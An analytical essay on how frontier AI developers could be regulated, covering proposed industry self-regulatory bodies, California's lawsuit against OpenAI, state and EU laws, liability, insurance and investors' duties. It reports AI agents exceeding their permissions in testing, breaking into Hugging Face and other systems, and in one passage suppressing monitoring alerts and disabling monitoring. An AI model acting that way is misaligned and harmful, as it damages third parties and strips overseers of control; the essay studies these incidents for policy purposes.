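Four cases can't prove that all five conditions are necessary. But Responsible Care shows that measurement achieves little when nobody acts on the results. Sanctions are also of little use if the regulator doesn't know when to apply them, as happened with the 737 MAX.

Frontier AI does badly on most of these. Nearly every major American developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, though Thomas noted in April that xAI did not. Any member could leave and keep selling its models. The White House accord has deadlines but no penalties.

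Performance is hard to measure. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment." Models outgrow the tests, and a developer may change a model after certification. Counting incidents, such as the times an agent exceeds its permissions, would be a start. But a developer that monitored its agents closely would find more incidents and look worse than one that didn't, so all developers would have to monitor to the same standard.

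The biggest difference from nuclear power may be that AI developers have less to lose from one another's accidents. Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast in the months when the public learned of the break-ins, so customers did not abandon the industry. Most nuclear companies in the 1980s were also local monopolies, so they could share their best methods without losing customers and could usually recover the cost of safety through electricity bills. By contrast, when OpenAI holds back a model, Anthropic may win some of its business. A much worse accident could give developers a common interest in one another's safety, but it would be better to have the institution before that happens.

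### Who would supervise an industry body for AI?

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), a private body that the industry would fund and a federal department, such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy, would oversee. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, announced the white paper on 25 June. The FARO could pay market salaries, and its staff could hold security clearances. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, but the paper does not give either group a majority. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent.

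At first, each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed the framework. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Once the FARO had agreed on technical standards, auditors could test the models directly.

In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, added a plan for testing in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough.

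Thomas, a Harvard law student whose article Google's paper links to, would make membership compulsory from the start. Congress would create a new agency and require developers above a certain size to join a body overseen by the agency, probably the Frontier Model Forum. If a model scored too high on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to complete further tests before release. If the developer released the model without completing them, the body could fine the developer and suspend the model, and the agency could sue if the body did nothing.

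Thomas's plan is the closest of these to FINRA. It would also ease the antitrust problem, because Congress would authorise the cooperation. Google's first stage is weaker. Auditors would see "predefined, standardized, and focused sets of documents", which would probably not have included the warnings at OpenAI in May. Companies could respond to findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would then go only to the FARO. INPO also keeps its findings confidential, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every plant. Google's paper does not propose stationing anyone inside a developer.

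Like the OpenAI Foundation's veto, all three plans focus on release, so they might not prevent another break-in during an internal test. Google would require plans for responding to incidents and protecting unreleased models, which would help somewhat.

The federal government has not adopted any of these plans. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reported in July that the administration was considering one. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), a Chinese summary of later reporting, cites unnamed sources who said the idea stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

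Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It might accredit auditors and set rules for reporting incidents. Without a statute, it would resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with better auditors, and it would lack the backing that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body.

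Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Dario Amodei favoured something stronger, a federal agency like the FAA with the power to block a model from its first day. That would solve the problem of sanctions, but the 737 MAX case suggests that the agency would also need its own experts and a way to hear from developers' staff without going through their managers.

### Would the companies capture it?

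A regulator is captured when it starts serving the industry it regulates. Nguyen and colleagues compare a body that developers fund to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also warn that public representatives on a board can acquire conflicts of interest over time. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory body could be part of AI regulation, but never all of it.

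Thomas replies that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that open rule-making with public comment would be an improvement. He also thinks a dozen developers would be easier to watch than 3,000 brokers. But he concedes that a dozen powerful members could dominate the body more easily, and he would give each a board seat. Independent directors should at least outnumber them.

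Nguyen and colleagues would go further by having only funders outside the industry pay for deciding what counts as safe, while developers pay for shared testing equipment. This seems better than relying on directors' good character. The Gujarat experiment also suggests that auditors report more honestly when the companies they inspect do not choose or pay them directly.

### Would it keep smaller companies out?

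Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told CNBC that a small group of companies should not set the rules for everyone, according to Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026). Established developers could write requirements that they already meet but that newcomers would find expensive.

Thomas answers that a frontier model costs billions of dollars in compute, so the cost of compliance would hardly deter anyone who could afford to build one. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier and give developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, seats on the board. These are good answers to the worry about cost, but a rule can exclude companies in other ways. For instance, if a rule required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release, no open model could comply, because nobody can recall copies people have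 already downloaded. Such a rule might still be justified, but competitors who sell closed models should not decide whether it is.

### What counts as frontier?

An industry body also needs a rule for who must join. Google would start with developers of models trained using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. It acknowledges that this is a crude measure of danger, and would soon replace it with tests of what a model can do, especially in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

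Compute is a crude measure, but a developer can estimate it before training begins. Nobody can know a model's abilities before testing it, so a rule based only on abilities might not apply until a dangerous model already existed. A sensible compromise would be to require every developer above a certain amount of compute to join the body and submit to testing, and then to base each model's safeguards on the results. The body could also test a smaller model if there was evidence that it was unusually capable.

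Whoever sets the body's remit decides which dangers it will examine. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) makes this complaint about Google's plan, which leaves matters such as jobs and children's safety to other laws. A narrow remit is probably right for a body of weapons and security experts, as long as other authorities deal with the rest.

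### Can a private body hold this much power?

American courts limit how far Congress may hand government power to private organisations. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper on this problem by law professor Kevin Frazier. One proposed solution is to give the supervising agency the final say over rules and penalties, as the SEC has over FINRA's.

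Even FINRA's powers are open to legal challenge. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If courts treated a self-regulatory body for AI the same way, it might be unable to ban a developer without prior government review, even in an emergency. The supervising agency would need staff who could review such a decision within days.

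## What can courts and regulators already hold developers to?

Congress has not created an agency to supervise AI developers, but developers must already obey older laws against misleading or endangering the public, and a few newer laws written for them. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks that AI agents had carried out on their own. Reuters described it as the first such suit by a state.

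### What does California allege?

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in San Francisco against OpenAI Group and its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the break-in at Hugging Face was the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The press has not reported any court ruling on these allegations or a formal answer from OpenAI.

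According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI has publicly disclosed or outside researchers have found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the figure comes from OpenAI's own reporting and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. One case might be a single agent sending a question to an outside chatbot, or hundreds of agents breaking into another company.

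A list of the incidents would clarify what the number means, but the state says OpenAI refused to provide one. According to the state's complaint, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified. It told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that since July it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. It also said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

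OpenAI is right that it is not alone, since Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. That is not much of a legal defence, because a company can't excuse its own conduct by showing that others did the same. It is a better policy argument, because an order against OpenAI would leave its rivals free to run the same tests.

### Did OpenAI mislead the public?

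California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. If the attorney general sues OpenAI under this law, the state does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on what it said.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI has conceded that it did not use monitoring on the July tests, so the dispute will likely be over what it promised. A court would probably treat "we take safety seriously" as ordinary corporate talk that nobody relies on. A statement that staff watch every experimental agent would be much riskier for OpenAI, because it is specific and a court can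 check it.

The state may also have to show that the statements mattered to the people who read them. Someone paying for ChatGPT to help with spreadsheets may not care how OpenAI tests unreleased models, but a bank that gives OpenAI's agents access to its own systems would have more reason to.

Bonta also relies on some of OpenAI's disclosures. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This disclosure is useful evidence that the tests were dangerous, but weaker evidence of deception, since OpenAI made it publicly.

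### Is unsafe testing a public nuisance?

A public nuisance, such as a factory that fouls a town's air, unreasonably interferes with the health, comfort or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe testing's potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

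The difficulty is that the July attack directly harmed one company. Bonta cites other incidents, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites, but much of his case concerns possible future harm. Courts can act against a threatened nuisance, but they will want to know how likely the harm is, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for having promoted lead paint for home use decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply the state's nuisance law to Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioids, partly because the company did not control the drugs after selling them. OpenAI would find that argument harder to make, because it was running the tests itself when its agents got out.

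### What could California win?

The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

The penalty could be very small or very large, depending on what the court counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its recent rate. A court could instead count each misleading communication. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties calculated that way against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic implants. A million violations would cost each OpenAI defendant up to $2.5 billion.

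The court order matters more than the money, because it could require OpenAI to monitor its tests before anyone else gets hurt. A judge would need expert help to write it, because an order to "test safely" would be too vague to enforce and a detailed list of safeguards might be out of date within months.

California has some reason to be lenient with AI companies. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, they attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a future attorney general might be less willing to sue an AI company, particularly in a recession.

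### Other plaintiffs want courts to go further

Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, and in September asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in November. Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Those suits mainly concern harm to users, but the states also want to bar OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

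Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits, like the state, rely on California's unfair-competition law. One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, had opposed OpenAI's restructuring.

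Under the same law, the nonprofits, unlike Bonta, must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, in *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, by accepting that staff time spent responding to a harmful practice can count. The nonprofits would still have to persuade a judge to use a consumer statute to halt much of an industry.

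The evidence in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes the companies' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and a passage on catastrophe in Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic had to warn investors of serious risks, but if such candour helps plaintiffs win lawsuits, executives will have a reason to say less in public when the law doesn't require disclosure.

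### What do the new state laws require?

The title page of Bonta's complaint cites only the two older laws and not SB 53, the state's own law on frontier AI. That law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days
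- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
- send that office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

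The Hugging Face break-in shows how much can fall outside these rules. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could dispute each part of that definition. The October discovery that agents could disable monitoring seems to fit it better than the July attack does, at least if those agents acted deceptively.

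New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it imposes duties that closely resemble California's, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The permanent office is probably more useful than the larger fine, since its staff could learn what normal incident reports look like and notice when a developer stops sending them.

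Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits, which the state's attorney general can enforce. SB 53 lets a developer declare that it follows its own framework, and an official may have little reason to doubt this until something goes wrong. An auditor can check the claim before then. As in Gujarat, a lot will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor.

All three states leave developers to write most of their own safety rules, so a developer with a thin framework has little to violate.

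### What does the EU require?

The EU AI Act itself specifies some of what developers must do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office oversees compliance, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

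The Act's duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a code of practice in 2025 to explain how a developer can meet them. The code's safety and security chapter calls for a safety framework, a report on each model before release, and prompt notice of serious incidents. A developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole EU code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but complying with the Act is not, so Meta must find another way to show the Commission that it complies. Developers that reject the code have to work out their own way to comply and defend it to a regulator, which gives them a reason to sign. The White House accord gives them no such reason, since rejecting it saves them some work.

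### When does a promise become enforceable?

In the United States, laws against deception can make a company's voluntary promise enforceable. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the commission has used it since the 1990s against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Many of those companies had not been legally required to promise privacy, but customers were entitled to rely on the promises once the companies made them.

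Facebook's case shows the usual sequence. The Federal Trade Commission accused the company of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2012 Facebook accepted an order to stop misrepresenting how it handled people's data. The commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek penalties when a company violates an order. In 2019 it decided that Facebook had violated its order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

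Suppose an AI developer announces that an independent auditor has checked its safeguards, as the White House accord envisages, but the auditor has seen only a slide presentation. The Federal Trade Commission could call that deceptive even though the accord has no penalties of its own, and state attorneys general could do the same under state consumer laws. A company that presents a voluntary framework to the public as true can therefore face legal risk over it, even if it keeps the framework separate from the document it files under SB 53.

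But laws against deception mostly enforce honesty. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it said so openly, and a customer who signed up afterwards could hardly claim to have been misled. A developer that promised nothing would be even safer from this kind of suit. SB 53 and the EU code reduce this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework or show how they manage risk, but a company's lawyers can still weaken a commitment by replacing "we will" with "we aim to".

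### Models that stay inside the company

Most rules for AI developers, like the plans for an industry body, focus on release and could miss an internal test. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper examined American and European rules as they stood in 2025 and found that unclear definitions may leave internal systems outside a rule. Where a rule does apply, an assessment can miss the changes a company keeps making to its system afterwards. Regulators also depend on the company to tell them that an internal system exists.

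The EU AI Act illustrates the problem with definitions. It does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to its preamble, a model used for purely internal processes may also fall outside the Act if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that keeps a new model private and uses it only to design the next one could argue that the Act does not cover it, even if it is the developer's most capable model. Regulators could answer that the model is essential to the products it helps to create, and nobody knows which reading a court would accept.

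SB 53 is clearer, since it explicitly covers catastrophic risk from internal use. But the state receives only a summary of the developer's own assessment. If OpenAI had assessed its May tests without knowing about the warnings one of its teams had seen, even an accurate summary would have left out those warnings.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan instead proposed regulating the developer as a company, and choosing which companies to cover based on characteristics such as their spending on AI research. Governments already supervise banks in roughly this way. A bank examiner asks whether a bank manages its risks even when the bank isn't introducing a new kind of mortgage. An AI regulator with similar powers could ask who receives warnings about an agent and who can stop a test, whether or not the developer plans to release anything.

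This would suit the July incident well, because the failure lay as much in how OpenAI's teams communicated as in any particular model. Developers would also find it harder to avoid a rule by training just below a compute threshold or by improving an old model instead of building a new one.

The main objection to a rule based on spending is that it would miss a small company that built something dangerous, for example by cheaply copying a leading model's abilities. It could also put a very large company under close supervision for harmless research. SB 53 applies most of its duties only to developers that meet both a revenue test and a compute test, so a start-up that raised $10 billion and trained a frontier model before selling anything would escape them. A rule triggered by either high spending or a dangerous capability would cover more of these cases than one that requires both revenue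 and compute.

### Why might a rational company refuse a worthwhile precaution?

The threat of lawsuits can also prevent harm that no regulator has thought of, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid causing it. This works only if the company has enough money to cover the damage.

Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, and a precaution costing $10 billion would reduce that chance to 0.5 percent. The expected harm would fall from $50 billion to $25 billion. The developer should take the precaution because it would save society $25 billion in expected harm, which is more than it would cost.

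But suppose the developer has $1 trillion in assets. If the disaster happens, it loses all of that and goes bankrupt, and the victims or the government bear the other $4 trillion. The precaution would therefore cut the developer's own expected loss from $10 billion (1 percent of $1 trillion) to $5 billion. Since the precaution costs $10 billion, a developer that cares only about money would decline it.

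| Developer's assets | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $2 trillion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $5 trillion | $50 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion |

A developer would need more than $2 trillion in assets before the precaution paid for itself, even if victims always won. If victims had only a 50 percent chance of proving who caused the harm, and the developer kept its assets whenever they failed, it would need more than $4 trillion.

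Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses what happens when defendants cannot pay for all the harm they cause. A person with no savings has little to fear from a large damages award, and a company facing a large enough disaster is in the same position. Limited liability makes the problem worse, because shareholders can lose their investment but normally do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. A large group can also put risky work in a subsidiary, and courts seldom make the parent company pay unless it has abused the arrangement. California has sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company, but much of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in the company, and a catastrophe would wipe out that stake.

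Victims might recover much less than a developer's market value suggests. Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion at its share sale, but most of that value was investors' hope of future profits, which a court could not give to victims after the business had collapsed. Victims would have to seek payment mainly from the remaining cash and equipment, which lenders and suppliers would be claiming too. Shareholders would still have lost their $1 trillion, so the threat of liability might make them careful even if victims recovered little.

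The figures in the example are invented, and nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe so precisely. Executives also care about things the table leaves out, such as staying alive and avoiding prison. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted costly pauses that no court ordered. Liability should still work reasonably well for accidents the size of the one that affected Hugging Face. Monitoring the July tests would have cost far less than $5 billion, and OpenAI could easily pay for the damage. Liability fails when a precaution is expensive and the possible harm far exceeds what the company could pay for.

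### Can insurance cover the rest?

If a developer had to insure itself against the harm it might cause, an insurer would have a reason to inspect its safeguards and charge more when they were poor. The developer would then pay for some of the risk every year through its premiums, rather than only after a disaster, when it might be unable to cover the damage.

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that perhaps not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). This seems right for harm of $5 trillion, since the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together hold well under $1 trillion in capital.

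Developers have had trouble buying much smaller policies. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relayed a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money to cover more. The $300 million would cover many ordinary lawsuits, but only 0.006 percent of the harm in the example.

Other businesses may struggle to insure themselves against AI too. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in filings for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Some AI-specific policies exclude systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most frontier models. The market may improve, though. Insurers also excluded cyberattacks from ordinary policies at first and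 later sold separate cover for them.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed compulsory insurance as part of a broader reform. He would hold developers strictly liable for certain dangerous activities, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. He would also let courts add punitive damages for the risk a developer had taken, if its AI system caused a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe.

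Suppose a test causes $10 million of damage, and a jury finds that the test also carried a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion. The expected catastrophic harm was $5 billion. Charging the developer that amount while it can still pay would give it a reason to run safer tests.

A jury would have to choose that one in 1,000 on very little evidence, however, and a slightly different guess could change the award by billions of dollars. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. For $10 million of damage, the punitive award would usually have to be below $100 million. Legislators might avoid this limit by charging developers a fee for dangerous tests, but they would need the same uncertain estimates to set the fee.

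Compulsory insurance has a similar weakness, because insurers have data on millions of car accidents but none on AI catastrophes. If they charged too little, they would subsidise the most dangerous companies. If they charged too much or refused to sell cover, the requirement would act as a ban, and insurers would decide who may build frontier AI. Insurance can also make a developer less careful, unless the insurer checks the developer's safeguards or makes the developer pay part of any loss.

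A requirement to insure against smaller disasters would avoid some of these problems. Cover of, say, $20 billion would add little to what victims could collect from a developer with $1 trillion, but it would help people harmed by a poorer company, and insurers would have a financial reason to inspect both. Developers could be required to help pay for one another's losses above that level, as American reactor operators are. Anthropic would then have a financial reason to worry about OpenAI's tests. Rivals might use inspections to learn one another's trade secrets, so an independent body would have to carry them out.

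No realistic pool would reach $5 trillion, and the government would probably have to deal with the rest. For risks of that size, a law requiring the $10 billion precaution would be more reliable than a threat to collect money the developer won't have. Such a law would also need a regulator able to tell which precaution was worth $10 billion.

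## What do investors, lenders and computing suppliers owe?

If a disaster bankrupted a developer, limited liability would normally protect its shareholders from its unpaid debts, and its chip suppliers would keep what it had paid them. Any duty these backers have to prevent the disaster therefore comes mostly from standards that governments have endorsed but not made into law.

### Causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

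The best-known standard is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which distinguish three ways a company can be involved in harm:

- A company that causes harm, by acting or failing to act, should stop.
- A company that contributes to harm someone else causes should end its contribution and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm.
- A company may have contributed nothing and still be directly linked to the harm, because a business partner caused it in connection with the company's own operations, products or services. It should then try to prevent or reduce the harm.

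Leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. A company without enough leverage should try to gain more, for example by offering its partner incentives or working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship. If it stays because it has no other source for an essential product, it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm.

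In the July incident, OpenAI caused the break-in at Hugging Face. A cloud company whose machines ran the tests would be directly linked to the break-in, and would have contributed to it if it had pressed OpenAI to skip the monitoring. A chip maker that sold through the cloud company would also be linked, because Ruggie (2016), who wrote the principles, explained in a letter that the link holds for suppliers "at whatever tier".

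The principles create no new obligations in international law, and they cover only human rights. A break-in at a software company does not fit them very well, although the theft of private data would.

### What the OECD expects of AI's backers

In February 2026, the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance applies the same three relations to a wider range of harms and addresses venture funds, banks, cloud providers and chip makers as well as developers.

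Under the OECD's definition, a company contributes to a harm if it substantially facilitates the harm or gives someone an incentive to cause it. In one example, a company contributes by selling worker-monitoring software to a firm with a record of unlawful union-busting, which uses it to find and dismiss organisers. In another, a university says it wants the same software for research and then secretly monitors its own staff. The seller has not contributed in that case, because neither the stated purpose nor the university's record gave it any warning.

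A company linked to a harm through a business partner can also come to contribute to it over time if it knows of the harm, keeps doing business with the partner and does nothing about it. After the break-ins of summer 2026, a large investor in OpenAI or Anthropic could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

The OECD's guidance is voluntary too. Governments that follow its wider guidelines for multinational companies run offices that hear complaints and offer mediation, but these offices cannot fine anyone. The EU has made some due diligence compulsory for very large companies, but its directive mainly concerns their suppliers and does not cover lending and investing by banks and funds.

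OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups, complained in *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI* that the guidance's final text did not identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. An investor that has to draw up its own list could leave out dangerous internal tests.

### A venture fund with contractual rights

Venture funds often negotiate rights that ordinary shareholders lack, such as a board seat, regular internal information and a veto over selling the company. A fund that only bought shares in OpenAI would be directly linked to the July incident, since its money helped pay for the research. It would have contributed to it if it had made its next payment depend on a launch date it knew left no time for proper safeguards.

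Investors have already used such conditions to influence how a developer is governed. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, said it would invest billions of dollars less in OpenAI if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid the rest of the money. OpenAI wanted to restructure anyway, so the condition may not have affected its decision. But an investor that can make funding depend on a new corporate structure could also make it depend on monitoring every internal test.

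A venture fund has substantial duties both before and after it invests. It has the most leverage before it invests, so it should find out then who receives warnings and who can stop a test, and put any promises the developer makes in the contract. If the developer later ignores a warning, the fund should use its board seat to object. The fund's special rights usually end when the developer goes public.

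### A technology company that owns shares and sells compute

Amazon and Google cannot vote their shares in Anthropic, but Anthropic depends on their data centres and earns much of its revenue through their cloud services. A backer in this position is more likely than most to contribute to harm, because its contracts can reward speed.

For example, Google can make $30 billion of Anthropic's funding conditional on revenue targets. Almost all finance rewards growth, so a target alone is probably not a substantial contribution to harm. But suppose Anthropic stopped training for three months to fix a dangerous fault, missed a target and lost the funding. If it later released a faulty model to avoid losing funding again, there would be a good case that Google had contributed to any resulting harm.

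The companies could largely avoid this by agreeing to suspend revenue targets and payment deadlines during a safety pause. An independent evaluator would have to confirm the reason for the pause, so that a developer could not present a bad quarter as a safety pause. The published accounts of Anthropic's contracts do not mention such a clause.

A cloud company can also check what its customers do. If one of Nvidia's H100 chips performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 100,000 chips for a month. The provider could spot a job of that size from its billing records without reading the customer's data. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who train models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when President Biden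 left office a year later.

These checks would reveal an unknown group secretly training a very large model, but they are much less useful for supervising a known developer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face probably looked like ordinary use of OpenAI's models to anyone who could see only how busy the machines were. To learn more, a cloud company would have to ask for incident reports or an evaluator's findings.

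Microsoft has shown that a provider can act on what it learns. In August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft reviewed its own business records, found support for parts of the report, and in September cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services. However, it acted only after the newspaper's investigation and employee protests, and The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

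### An index fund

An index fund buys shares in every company in a stock index, so it normally can't sell one developer's shares over that developer's conduct. When it buys shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to the previous owner, not the developer. The fund therefore hardly ever contributes to harm the developer causes, but it is still directly linked to that harm. In 2017 the OECD told institutional investors that even a small shareholding counts as a business relationship.

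Since the fund has to stay invested, its influence comes from asking questions and voting. It owes its clients and the public a considered vote, and should explain its reasons when a safety proposal comes up. It does not owe anyone a technical audit of each developer.

In the United States, someone who has held $2,000 of a listed company's shares for three years, or $25,000 for one, can usually put a proposal to a shareholder vote. The board normally doesn't have to follow the result. Under these rules, people who bought Anthropic shares at the November listing could not submit a proposal until November 2027.

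By then the rules on shareholder proposals may have changed. Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026) reported that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission had proposed in September to end federal oversight of these proposals and leave it to the states. A conservative activist asked Microsoft to keep the current thresholds for one more year, and it agreed.

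Recent shareholder proposals on AI have drawn considerable support but have not passed. McLauchlan (2026), in *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*, reported that 86 percent of the votes at the Canadian e-commerce company went against such a proposal in June. The board had called it a "solution in search of a problem." Some Shopify shares carry extra votes, and the proposal's backers estimated that about 27 percent of independent shareholders had supported it.

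An order of Catholic nuns leads a shareholder campaign at Microsoft for a report on whether the company's checks stop customers from using its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement in favour of the proposal, reports that it received over 26 percent support in 2025. The 56 shareholders behind the new version together hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, less than the company's average daily profit. AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026) reports that a second vote was due on 8 December 2026 and that the board recommended rejecting the proposal.

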